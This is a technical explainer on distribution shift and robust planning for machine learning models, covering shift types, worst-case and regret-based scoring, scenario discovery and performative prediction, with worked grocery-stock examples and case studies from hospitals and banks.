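# Preparing machine learning systems for sudden or large changes in the conditions they operate in

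## What changes when a system's operating conditions change

A machine learning system learns its rules from examples. Its developers collect training data, which are records of past cases that pair inputs with the outcome that followed. An algorithm then adjusts a model until its predictions match those outcomes closely on average. Next, the developers deploy the model, which means they use it on new cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The conditions the model then works in (its inputs, its users, its surroundings and the rules that apply to it) are its deployment domain.

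A grocery delivery company might use a model to tell customers, before they order, whether a product will be on the shelf, as Instacart was already doing when the 2020 pandemic began. The inputs might be the product, the store, the weekday, the hour and the time since a shopper last found the item. After a year, the company has millions of records of these inputs and whether the shopper found the item. It fits the model to most of the records and tests it on the rest. If the model is right for 95% of the held-back records, the company expects it to be right about 95% of the time next month too.

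That expectation depends on next month's orders following the same probability distribution as last year's, with the same mix of inputs and the same chance of each outcome given the inputs. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) write in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* that all the famous learning algorithms work well only under this assumption. They give the example of a spam filter trained on an office mailbox. When its owner copies the settings to a home computer, the filter starts treating personal mail as spam. The check on held-back orders would not detect such a failure, because those orders come from the same year and stores as the training data. In *Shift happens*, Eastwood (2024) blames a number of costly failures on this mismatch between the conditions of development and use. A difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use is called distribution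 shift.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models what students know, sorts shifts by which of these factors changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same three categories for large general-purpose models.

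In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, the grocery company might sign up thousands of pensioners, who order on weekday mornings. A product is as likely as before to be in stock at a given store and hour. The model's average accuracy can still fall, because it was trained on few weekday-morning orders and now makes many more predictions about them.

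**Label shift** is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y), while the mix of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose a lorry drivers' strike raises the share of missing items from 10% to 30% but doesn't change the mix of products, stores and hours among either missing or found items. Suppose also that "fresh bread, small store, evening" is three times as common among missing items as among found ones. Before the strike, the odds that such an item is missing are 3 × 10:90, a probability of 25%. During the strike they are 3 × 30:70, or 56%, so the right answer for the same input changes from "probably there" to "probably not". Label shift therefore changes P(Y | X) as well, but the new overall share of missing items is enough to correct the predictions.

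**Concept shift** has no such simple correction. The relation P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same input needs a different answer. For example, when customers start hoarding flour, a large store that nearly always had it in stock at noon on Tuesdays is now nearly always out, while milk is unaffected. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

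Real events mix all three kinds of change. A lockdown changes who orders, how much is missing, and which products are missing when. The terms for these changes are also used inconsistently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, and separates "virtual drift" (in the inputs) from "real drift" (in the relation between inputs and outcomes). This distinction matters in practice because staff can notice a change in the inputs by watching the inputs, but they typically need to know outcomes to notice a change in the relation.

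### Size, speed and reach

Concept shifts can differ so much that they need opposite responses. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) proposed measuring these differences instead of describing them loosely. They define the magnitude of a shift as the distance between the distributions before and after it. One distance they use, the Hellinger distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They suggest that it probably makes sense to keep the model after a small sudden shift and refine it as evidence comes in, but that it might be best to drop the model and start afresh after a large one.

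Changes also differ in how much of the input space they affect. Webb and colleagues call the part where the relation between inputs and right answers changes the "scope". A new type of financial fraud changes the right answer only for transactions of that type, and the fraud model stays valid for the rest. In the grocery case, a bakery that moves its delivery from six in the morning to noon changes the right answer for one shelf, while hoarding changes it for hundreds of products in every store on the same afternoon.

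Shifts also differ in speed. Webb and colleagues give the examples of a market crash and a recession. Both end with share prices following a new pattern, but the crash gets there almost at once. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* counts a shift as abrupt only if the transition takes no time at all, while Webb and colleagues allow a maximum duration that depends on the application. For someone who has to run a system, it is more useful to call a shift abrupt if it happens faster than the normal cycle of checking and retraining. A change that takes ten days is then abrupt for a model on a quarterly cycle and gradual for one that its owners rebuild every night.

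Some sudden changes also reverse themselves. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, the day of online discounts after Thanksgiving, when a shop's sales differ from those on any other day of the year. A system that adapts to that Monday can perform worse on Tuesday, unless something restores the old model. Cyber Monday and the seasons come at known times, unlike a crash.

### Why abrupt shifts are a separate problem

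Ordinary maintenance handles most of a slow shift. Suppose the grocery company retrains its model every Sunday on the last twelve weeks of orders. If tastes drift over a year, the training data are never far out of date. But if hoarding starts on a Monday, eleven-twelfths of the training data still predate it the following Sunday, and at a steady volume of orders it takes six weeks for the new conditions to make up half. Meanwhile the model keeps producing predictions in the usual format. Human review can also be too slow, since a committee that meets monthly can miss the worst of the hoarding entirely.

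Errors also stop being independent. If a model handles 1,000 orders a day and each has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, about 50 will go wrong on a typical day, and between 36 and 64 on about 95% of days, so the company can hire enough people to deal with them. After an abrupt shift, hundreds of predictions fail on the same day for the same reason, and the same few people have to handle all the refunds, complaints and manual corrections.

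The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used commercial system that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The model flagged 9% of patients per day three weeks before the first case and 21% three weeks after. The daily total of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university switched the alerts off between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

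Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The study is therefore weak evidence that the model got worse. It is much better evidence that a sudden change can overwhelm a model's users at many hospitals within the same few weeks, whether or not the model is still accurate. Alerts generally increased at the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied.

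The last and most basic difficulty is that no data from the new conditions exist when an abrupt shift begins. During a slow shift, there is always some recent experience to learn from. On the first day of a lockdown, the company has no data on how customers order during one, so any preparations it has made were based on assumptions.

### Why some assumption is always needed

No method can handle a change in conditions without assumptions about how the new conditions relate to the old ones. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that tells photos of cats from photos of dogs. Suppose that overnight every "cat" becomes a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat", while the photos stay the same. The classifier could not detect the change from the photos alone.

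A model that predicts whether grocery items will be found or missing could face two possible futures with identical orders. In one, every outcome follows the old pattern, and in the other, every outcome is the opposite. Any prediction is right in exactly one of the two futures, so any method's error rates in the two add up to 1. In at least one future, then, the method is wrong half the time or more, which is no better than a coin toss. More training data do not help, because the past is the same in both futures. Kellis, in *Dataset Shift*, an MIT lecture on machine learning for healthcare, therefore calls the general task "an impossible problem" until someone adds an assumption or some information about the new conditions.

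Labels do not flip overnight in practice, but a learner can fail under milder changes too. The most popular assumption about such changes is covariate shift, which lets the inputs change in any way as long as the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that this assumption is too weak for a learner that has labelled data from the old conditions and only unlabelled inputs from the new ones. The old and new inputs must also be similar, and some single model available to the learner must do well in both conditions. If either requirement is not met, some cases defeat every algorithm. In the version that Redko and colleagues give for dissimilar inputs, there is always some labelling, consistent with covariate shift, for which the learner's error is at least one half with probability at least one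 half, however many examples it has.

In a shop, for example, the relation between the length of the queue at opening time and the amount of flour on the shelf may be stable, but a model has no chance to learn how it holds for a queue of 300 people if no such queue occurs in the training data. According to Kellis, unlimited old data suffice for the best possible predictions if the relation stays fixed and every kind of input that can occur in the new conditions could also occur in the old ones. In practice data are limited, and a common remedy is reweighting, which gives more influence to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben David and colleagues showed that reweighting can help greatly on one task and do serious damage on another, even when the learner can't use its data to tell which task it faces.

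Another problem, probably the most important one for abrupt shifts, is that on the first day the company usually can't calculate the theoretical upper limits on its model's error in the new conditions. The limits that Redko and colleagues survey typically add up the error in the old conditions, a measure of how far the inputs have moved, and a term for how well any one model could serve both conditions. The company can use unlabelled orders to estimate how far the inputs have moved, but the last term usually requires at least some outcomes from the new conditions, and the company has none yet.

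The choice is therefore between assumptions. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025), which tests models on data in the form of networks, notes that methods for unseen conditions differ in what they assume is invariant and in how they estimate it. Jalaldoust (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, describes a favoured assumption: the causal mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same, while the mechanisms that produce the inputs may change. This has some appeal for groceries. Stock on the shelf is yesterday's stock plus deliveries minus sales, in a panic as in a normal week, so a model with live figures for deliveries and sales is more likely to keep working than one that relies on "Tuesday noon". Whether such an assumption holds in a given business depends on facts about that business and can't be proved by a theorem. Planning for worst-case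 risk, the highest expected loss over a stated set of possible conditions, also needs an assumption, because someone has to choose the set.

### What happened to banks' models in 2020

The pandemic offers some evidence that sudden shifts affect models in everyday use. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the results of an August 2020 survey by the Bank of England of the banks it supervises. The sample included 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks with operations in the UK, which together held around 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, but the analysis excludes them because they were too few to represent their sector.

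*How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*, a later article by the same team (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021), reports that around 35% of the banks, or about nine, said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. Only 8%, or about two, reported an improvement. The team thought the decline was probably due to large movements in economic variables such as unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers postpone payments), after which banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well.

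The banks surveyed were large, regulated firms with risk management staff, so the result is some evidence, but it records only their impressions. The survey was voluntary and reached the banks through their own supervisors, so some may have been reluctant to admit that a model had failed. Banks could describe an effect only as small or large, and the questions did not cover how many models were affected, what they were for, how the bank measured performance or how much money was at stake. A bank that reported no harm may still have had inaccurate models. Borrowers who have permission to skip payments do not default, so by August some lenders may not have had the outcomes that would reveal an error.

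The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) concluded that banks need more continuous monitoring and validation instead of static tests. The advice is sensible, but the survey did not compare banks that monitored continuously with banks that did not, so it doesn't show how much monitoring would have helped. Bholat and colleagues also worry that if many banks buy the same model from the same supplier, they may all go wrong at the same time. A survey of individual banks is poorly suited to examining that risk.

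### The order of preparation

Nobody can prepare for every shift, so preparation starts with a list of the ones worth taking seriously. For the grocery company, these might be a strike, a lockdown, a rationing rule and a failure of the stores' own stock records. The company then tests its current model under harsh versions of these and, where the model does badly, trains one that holds up better. Some shifts will still make the model unreliable, so the company needs signals that reveal them within hours and a fallback to use until the model is rebuilt, perhaps a plain notice that stock is uncertain. To rebuild it, the company collects data from the new conditions and trains on them. Finally, someone has to approve the changed model before it goes live. In a grocery app that may be one manager. For a medical device it can be a regulator, so the manufacturer needs to find out the regulator's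 requirements before a shift happens.

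## How worst-case preparation differs from average-case robustness testing

Suppose the grocery company has tested each model it might use on a normal month, a simulated strike and a simulated lockdown. It has to combine each model's three results before it can choose one. People use "robust" for several ways of combining them, and these can lead to opposite choices.

### Four ways to score a model

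A loss is a number for the cost of a prediction, such as the refund after a missing item. Write R(f, P) for the expected loss of a model f when cases follow the distribution P:

R(f, P) = E_P[loss of f]

Ordinary training and testing try to make this small for one P, the distribution behind the training data. A test of average-case robustness uses m altered conditions, P₁ to Pₘ, and takes the mean:

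mean loss = (1/m) · [R(f, P₁) + … + R(f, Pₘ)]

Worst-case risk replaces the mean with a maximum over an uncertainty set U, which contains every distribution the planner wants to guard against:

worst-case risk = max over P in U of R(f, P)

In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, for example, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) let U contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The model with the lowest worst-case risk has the lowest upper bound on expected loss across U, but that bound may not hold outside U.

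Maximum regret compares the model with the best available option g in each condition:

maximum regret = max over P in U of [R(f, P) − min over g of R(g, P)]

Some conditions are hard for every model. Subtracting the best achievable loss under each condition from a model's loss leaves only the loss that a better model could have avoided.

### A worked example

Say the company has three options. Model A is very accurate in normal months, model B is less accurate but relies on more stable inputs, and option C is a fixed rule that marks every product "stock uncertain". The company thinks 90% of months are normal, 8% have a mild shock and 2% have a severe one. The losses below are in thousands of pounds a month.

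| Option | Normal | Mild shock | Severe shock | Expected loss | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 40 | **6.02** | 40 | 26 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 15 | 8.3 | 15 | **3** |
| C | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | **14** | 9 |

A has the lowest expected loss of the three, at 0.90 × 5 + 0.08 × 9 + 0.02 × 40 = 6.02. C has the lowest worst-case loss, at 14, compared with 15 for B and 40 for A. B has the lowest maximum regret, where regret is the amount by which an option's loss exceeds the best achievable loss under the same conditions. The best achievable losses are 5, 9 and 14, and B exceeds them by 3, 1 and 1, so its maximum regret is 3. A's maximum regret is 26, from the severe shock, and C's is 9, from normal months.

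C is an odd choice because its loss is 1 lower than B's in a severe shock but 6 higher in every normal month. If the chance of a mild shock stays at 8%, C has a lower expected loss than B only when the chance of a severe shock is above about 83%. The break-even point between A and B is about 10%.

### What an average score hides

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, made average-case testing popular for image classifiers. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ordinary photos, such as blur, noise, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, the tester adds up a model's error rates over the five levels and divides by the total for AlexNet, an older reference model. The overall score is the mean of the 15 ratios. This gave researchers a common, easy-to-run measure, and a good score is real evidence that a model can handle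 damage such as blur and fog.

The score resembles an expected loss, but its weights are not probabilities. Fog counts as much as compression even if the camera never works outdoors. In the grocery example, weighting the three conditions equally gives mean losses of 18 for A, 11 for B and 14 for C, so B ranks first. If the test instead contains thirty versions of the mild shock and one severe shock, A ranks first again, with a mean loss of 10.0 against 10.2 for the next best, even though the models and the world are the same.

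Models with similar mean losses can also perform very differently in the worst condition. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, tested models on 43,793 small groups of molecules that were absent from the training data. Ordinary training gave a mean loss of 0.051, and training designed to limit bad outcomes gave 0.053. On the worst group, however, the losses were 16.04 and 7.16 respectively.

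The worst-case gap also calls for caution. The groups contain 3.6 molecules on average, so a single molecule could account for much of the maximum loss over more than 43,000 groups. At the 99th percentile, the losses were much closer, at 0.49 and 0.46. Maximums are noisy, which is one practical reason to prefer means in benchmarks.

### Wald, Savage and the choice of a rule

Worst-case decision rules are older than machine learning. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald described statistical decisions as a game against nature, in which the statistician picks a procedure and nature picks the true state of the world. Wald knew that nature isn't an opponent, but thought it reasonable to treat it as one when its choice is unknown. The result is the minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest maximum loss.

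*The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951), a review of Wald's work, measured loss as the shortfall from the best act in each state, now called regret. According to *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026), Savage was responding to the caution of Wald's rule. Savage thought that an individual always has some beliefs about probabilities to use, but that a group may have no shared beliefs, in which case a minimax rule is a possible compromise. This describes many companies fairly well, since the heads of operations and risk may never agree on the chance of a lockdown.

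Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, compares expected welfare, the worst-case rule and minimax regret, and finds no clearly best way to choose among undominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in some, and nearly everyone agrees that dominated options should be rejected. But none of A, B and C dominates another, so the company has to justify its choice of rule on other grounds.

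### The charge of excessive caution

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it gives up too much in likely conditions for protection in unlikely ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) illustrates this with a newspaper seller who buys papers for 0.10 each, sells them for 2.00 and must order before knowing demand. Estimated demand is about 100 papers, with a standard deviation of 10, and the uncertainty set contains demand distributions near that estimate.

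| Rule | Papers ordered | Lowest expected profit in the set | Highest expected profit in the set | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss on past data | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Lowest worst-case risk | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

Planning for the worst case raised the lowest profit by 0.21 and cut the highest by 1.54. This example favours the objection because unsold papers cost almost nothing, so a cautious order prevents little loss. Cautious ordering would compare better if unsold stock were expensive.

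The second half of the objection is that the worst-case choice depends on which scenarios the set includes. If the grocery company leaves out the severe shock, A has the lowest worst-case loss as well as the lowest expected loss, so omitting one scenario changes the choice from the most cautious option to the least cautious. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a case in which a decision that is robust for one uncertainty set is less robust, judged by another set, than a decision made with no protection.

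The set of conditions used for worst-case preparation can be too large or too small. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) mentions electricity planners, who may build unneeded infrastructure if their set is too large. Learning is generally impossible with no limit on the set, so Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, take the worst case only over distributions that spread widely across the possible inputs. This excludes a distribution concentrated on one unusual case, but it may also exclude a real crisis in which everyone orders the same ten products.

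Sets that are too small are perhaps the bigger danger with abrupt shifts. Duchi and Namkoong's set contains only reweighted versions of the training distribution. Reweighting can make evening orders ten times as common, but it cannot add a kind of order that the data lack. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online retailer whose model predicted which customers would stop buying. All the training data came from a period when discounts were 20% or less. Then the retailer ran a "buy one, get two free" promotion, and the model's accuracy score fell from 0.729 to 0.676 on customers who arrived afterwards. A planner working only from past discounts would probably have made the set too small to include this promotion.

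A worst-case figure is only as good as the set of conditions it covers, and it ignores how likely each condition is. Average-case testing also depends on which conditions someone chose to include in the mean, but worst-case planning at least requires the planner to write the set down.

### Minimax regret as a reply

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows that training for the lowest worst-case risk (distributionally robust optimization, or DRO) does not ensure small regret. The proof uses a yes-or-no outcome whose probability is between 50% and 100%. In the grocery example, the company must give one forecast of the chance that an item is on the shelf, and its loss is the squared error.

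If the forecast is 50%, the expected loss is 0.25 whatever the true chance is. Every other forecast has a higher expected loss than 0.25 when the true chance is 50%, so the DRO forecast is 50%. But if the items are always there, a forecast of 100% would have had no loss, so the regret of forecasting 50% is 0.25. A forecast of 75% has a maximum regret of 0.0625, a quarter as much. DRO gives up a large gain in good conditions because it optimizes for the noisiest condition, where even the best forecast is poor.

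Minimax regret is also useful when nobody knows the probabilities, because it limits how far the chosen option's expected loss can exceed that of the best option. In the three-option example, the minimax regret choice is B, and its expected loss is at most 3 above the best option's, whatever the probabilities of the three conditions. The gap can reach 9 for C and 26 for A. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result for systems that learn by trial and error, which must approximately minimise their maximum expected regret to be nearly optimal under all possible distribution shifts.

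But minimizing the maximum regret can also go wrong, as an example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Suppose one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 in two conditions, a second has 0.51 and 0.40, and a third has 0 and 1. Because the third model has the lowest loss in the first condition, the maximum regrets of the first two are 0.50 and 0.51. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model, although its loss is only 0.01 lower than the second's in the first condition and 0.50 higher in the other. Agarwal and Zhang concede that the DRO choice, the second model, is arguably right here.

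The rule's choice can also depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose the grocery company could close its app, with a loss of 60 in normal months and mild shocks but only 2 in a severe shock. Closing has a maximum regret of 55, so the company would not choose it. But including it as an option raises B's maximum regret to 13 and C's to 12, which moves the choice from B to C. A company that uses regret therefore has to decide carefully which options count as available.

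Kurtz and van Parys object that minimax regret can be too optimistic, giving even less protection in the worst case than a plan that ignores uncertainty. In the newspaper example, the regret rule does have the lowest worst-case profit of the three, 166.55. Fiechtner and Blanchet, in a later revision of their paper, reply that this optimism is sensible when newspapers are cheap and missed sales are expensive, and that the same rule can be cautious when newspapers cost more. Both sides have the arithmetic right. The reply seems convincing for a company that would survive either outcome, but the rule treats a missed profit and an actual loss alike, so it is of little use to a company that could go bankrupt.

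### Quantiles and tail averages

Another reply keeps some information about probability. Eastwood and colleagues treat the operating condition itself as a random draw and minimise a quantile of the loss:

quantile risk at level α = the smallest t for which Pr[R(f, P) ≤ t] ≥ α

A planner who sets α at 0.95 wants the lowest loss that the model will not exceed in 95% of conditions. Setting α at 1 gives the worst case, and 0.5 gives the median condition. On photos from 48 wildlife cameras that were absent from training, the model trained with α at 0.99 had a mean loss of 0.99 and a worst loss of 3.55, compared with 1.31 and 5.25 for ordinary training. A distributionally robust optimization (DRO) method trained for the worst camera did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Training with α at 0.99 did not raise the mean loss here, though 48 cameras are a small sample.

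The method assumes that future conditions come from the same pool as past ones. That is plausible for a new camera in the same kind of forest, but much less plausible for the first lockdown in a century. The method also needs many past conditions. Eastwood and colleagues say they could not meaningfully compare tail performance on standard datasets with only four or six domains, and a company with three recorded shocks would find it even harder.

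A quantile also ignores everything beyond its cut-off. In the grocery example, A has the lowest quantile risk at the 98% level, a loss of 9, because its possible loss of 40 is ignored. At 99%, that loss counts and C has the lowest risk. The average of the worst α share of outcomes, which finance calls conditional value at risk (CVaR), changes less abruptly with the chosen level. Over the worst 10% of months, A averages 15.2, B 11 and C 14, so B has the lowest risk. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports that, on two sets of medical images, a rule of this kind matched or beat other cautious methods on tail losses with little increase in mean loss. Its advantage grew as the shift became stronger.

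A condition with very noisy outcomes can still dominate a tail average even if it hasn't shifted, and giving it more weight in training does not help. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) therefore splits the squared error in each condition into a systematic part, which reflects how far the condition has shifted, and a random part, and applies the tail average only to the systematic part.

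### When to plan for the worst case

Unknown probabilities are the most common argument for a worst-case rule, but they are not enough to justify one by themselves. In the grocery example, A has a lower expected loss than B as long as severe shocks occur in fewer than about 10% of months. If months are independent and the rate were 10%, the probability of five years without a severe shock would be only 0.2%, so a clean record of that length makes a rate that high unlikely. The company doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 1% or 3%, because A has the lower expected loss either way. The choice is harder if the record is a poor guide to the future, for instance because the company has just entered a new country, and credible estimates run from 1% to 30%. Then the expected loss depends mostly on whose estimate the company uses, and minimax regret or a worst-case rule is easier to defend.

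Irreversible harm is a stronger reason. Expected loss makes sense when gains in good months can offset losses in bad ones. If the company has reserves of 30, a severe shock under model A bankrupts it, and at 2% a month the chance of at least one such shock within three years is about 52%. The company may therefore not survive long enough to benefit from A's low long-run average. In principle, it could include the loss from bankruptcy in the calculation. If that made the loss from a severe shock 400 instead of 40, A's expected loss would be 13.22 and B would have the lowest expected loss. Where people can't agree on the size of such a loss, as with a patient's death, a hard limit is more practical. The company can reject every option that could lose more than 30 and choose the lowest expected loss among the rest. This also selects B and avoids the heavy cost of C.

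Correlated failure matters because it changes the spread of the total loss without changing its mean. Suppose the company runs model A in fifty regions, each with the losses in the first table. The expected total is 301 a month whether or not the regions fail together. If shocks strike the regions independently, the total exceeds 400 in fewer than one month in fifty, but a severe shock that strikes every region at once brings that month's total to 2,000. A planner who expects simultaneous failures therefore can't rely on a mean score and has to look at the severe condition separately.

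Worst-case rules are a poor choice when errors are small, frequent, independent and easy to undo. A wrong prediction about oat milk costs the company a refund, and it can change the model the next day. They are also a poor choice when every option fails about equally in the worst condition, because the planner then gives up performance elsewhere for almost no benefit. Duan and colleagues compare the performance given up for robustness to an insurance premium, a useful comparison because premiums can be too high. Moving from A to B worsens the result by 3 in a normal month and improves it by 25 in a severe shock. Moving from B to C worsens it by another 6 in a normal month and improves it by only 1 more in a severe shock.

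They advise researchers to report both average and worst-case results. The worst-case figure should come with the list of conditions it covers, because a worst-case loss of 15 means little to a reader who doesn't know whether that list included a lockdown.

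## Listing the shifts that could happen in data and user behaviour

A list of conditions is useful only if the company can test a model against each entry. A first planning meeting at the grocery company might produce entries such as "supply problems" and "customers behave oddly", which are too vague to test. A testable entry specifies which quantities change, by how much, how fast, and for how long.

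### From a worry to a testable scenario

The natural starting point is the operational design domain, the written statement of the conditions in which the system should work. For the stock model, it might specify British supermarkets, orders between 6 am and 10 pm, no more than 2,000 orders a day, and stock records less than four hours old. The team then adds the model's assumptions, for example that stores restock overnight, that shoppers mark an item as missing only after looking for it, and that a product someone found an hour ago is probably still there. Negating any of these conditions or assumptions gives a possible shift.

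Next, the team goes through every input, label, user group and supplier and lists what could change within days. Labels are easy to forget, but they depend on shoppers tapping "not found", and a shopper with a queue of late orders may stop doing so. User groups include the managers who decide how the app uses a prediction, since they can change the model's effect without changing the model. The team also lists possible new rules on what data the company may keep.

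A causal diagram helps the team find where the model could fail. Its arrows run from deliveries and sales to stock, from stock to whether the shopper finds the item, and from the shopper's care to whether the record is right. The team marks each arrow as fixed or liable to change. The arrows from deliveries and sales to stock are fixed, but the assumption that an item found an hour ago is still there depends on how fast it sells. A shelf with 30 bags of flour lasts six hours at five bags an hour but only 45 minutes at 40 bags an hour, so during panic buying the model should predict that flour found an hour ago is now out of stock.

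The team can then rate each candidate. The figures here are invented, but a real list could look much the same.

| Scenario | Size | Speed | Warning time | Predictions affected at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Orders for dry goods triple | One day | A few days | 40% |
| Drivers' strike | Missing items rise from 10% to 30% | One day | Two weeks | All |
| Stock records stop arriving | One input vanishes | Minutes | None | All |
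| Shoppers stop recording missing items | 80% of labels vanish | A few days | None | None until the next retraining |
| Customers learn which refund claims nobody checks | False claims rise from 1% to 10% | A week | Known launch date | 5% |

Good sources for the numbers include past shocks, supplier contracts and places where the shift came earlier. For example, researchers used data from Italy's lockdown to prepare forecasts for France. A range usually reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. The team might define "supply problems" as a month in which orders for dry goods rise overnight to between two and four times normal and deliveries arrive up to five days late. The team also needs to say what counts as failure, such as losing more than £30,000 in that month.

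### Searching many futures for the ones that break a plan

Several shifts can also happen at once. Five uncertain quantities with five levels each give 3,125 combinations, and a team that picks three combinations by intuition will probably pick ones that resemble the last crisis.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making (RDM) for problems of this sort. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes RDM as suited to "deep uncertainty", where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or how actions lead to consequences. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as using computers to improve decisions instead of predictions. In slides on the website of CSPO, a science policy centre, Lempert calls this doing the analysis "backwards".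 Analysts start with a strategy and look for the scenarios in which it misses its goals.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* breaks the method into four steps. First, the decision-makers agree on the goals, options and uncertain quantities. Analysts then run a computer model many times and store how each plan performs in each plausible future. There can be thousands or millions of these futures, according to Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*. In the third step, scenario discovery, the analysts use statistics and graphics to find clusters of futures that reveal a plan's weaknesses. Finally, the decision-makers weigh whether a fix is worth its cost, or start again with a new plan.

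Suppose the grocery company lets demand vary from normal to four times normal, delivery delays from zero to five days, and the share of stores without stock records from none to half. It draws 1,000 combinations evenly from these ranges and simulates a month under each one. The current plan fails in 240 of them. The analysts look for a short rule that picks out the failures, and find "demand above three times normal and deliveries more than two days late". This rule covers 200 of the combinations, and the plan fails in 180 of those.

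Analysts usually judge such a rule by its density and coverage. Density is the share of matching futures in which the plan fails, here 180/200 or 90%. Coverage is the share of all failures that the rule captures, here 180/240 or 75%. Analysts need another rule to capture the other 60 failures, perhaps one that involves missing stock records. They can run the same search with regret instead of loss.

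The company drew the futures evenly rather than by likelihood, so the 240 failures do not mean that the plan has a 24% chance of failing. The company considers probability only at the end, when it asks how likely it is that demand more than triples while deliveries run over two days late. Its buyers may have useful views on this much narrower question, even if they had none on "supply problems".

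The method's main weakness is that it depends on the simulator's assumptions. If the simulator's author assumed that customers decide independently, the database contains no panics, however many futures it holds. The evidence for the method is also limited. RAND has used it for water planning, energy and coastal protection, so large organisations can evidently carry it out. It is much harder to establish whether the resulting plans do better than others, because nobody can observe the same coastline over the same fifty years under two different plans.

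### When users react to the model

Some shifts happen because people respond to the model's predictions. A list built only from news events such as lockdowns, which would happen with or without the model, will miss these shifts.

People may change their inputs to get a better decision, a problem researchers call strategic classification. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of bank customers who alter their financial details to game a credit model until it no longer works. A customer might move borrowed money into a savings account the week before applying, which raises the balance without making the customer more able to repay. Applicants with that balance then default more often than similar applicants did in the training data, which is a concept shift.

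Predictions can also change outcomes when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Performative Prediction* and showed that strategic classification is a special case. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a lender that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Predictions can also make themselves less likely to come true, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls these "self-negating". For example, if a warning of heart disease leads to successful treatment, it will look like a false alarm in next year's data.

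Let D(f) be the distribution of cases that arises once the company deploys model f. The loss that matters is then what *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls performative risk:

performative risk = R(f, D(f))

Changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases it receives. A company's past data come from cases that arose while the old model was in use, so a new model can do well on those data and still fail after launch.

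Retraining is the usual response, and sometimes it works. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. Suppose the app shows customers the chance that a store is out of flour, a higher figure makes them rush there, and the true chance is 20% plus half of whatever the app shows. If the app shows 20%, the true chance is 30%. After retraining, the app shows 30% and the true chance is 35%. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 40%, which is correct.

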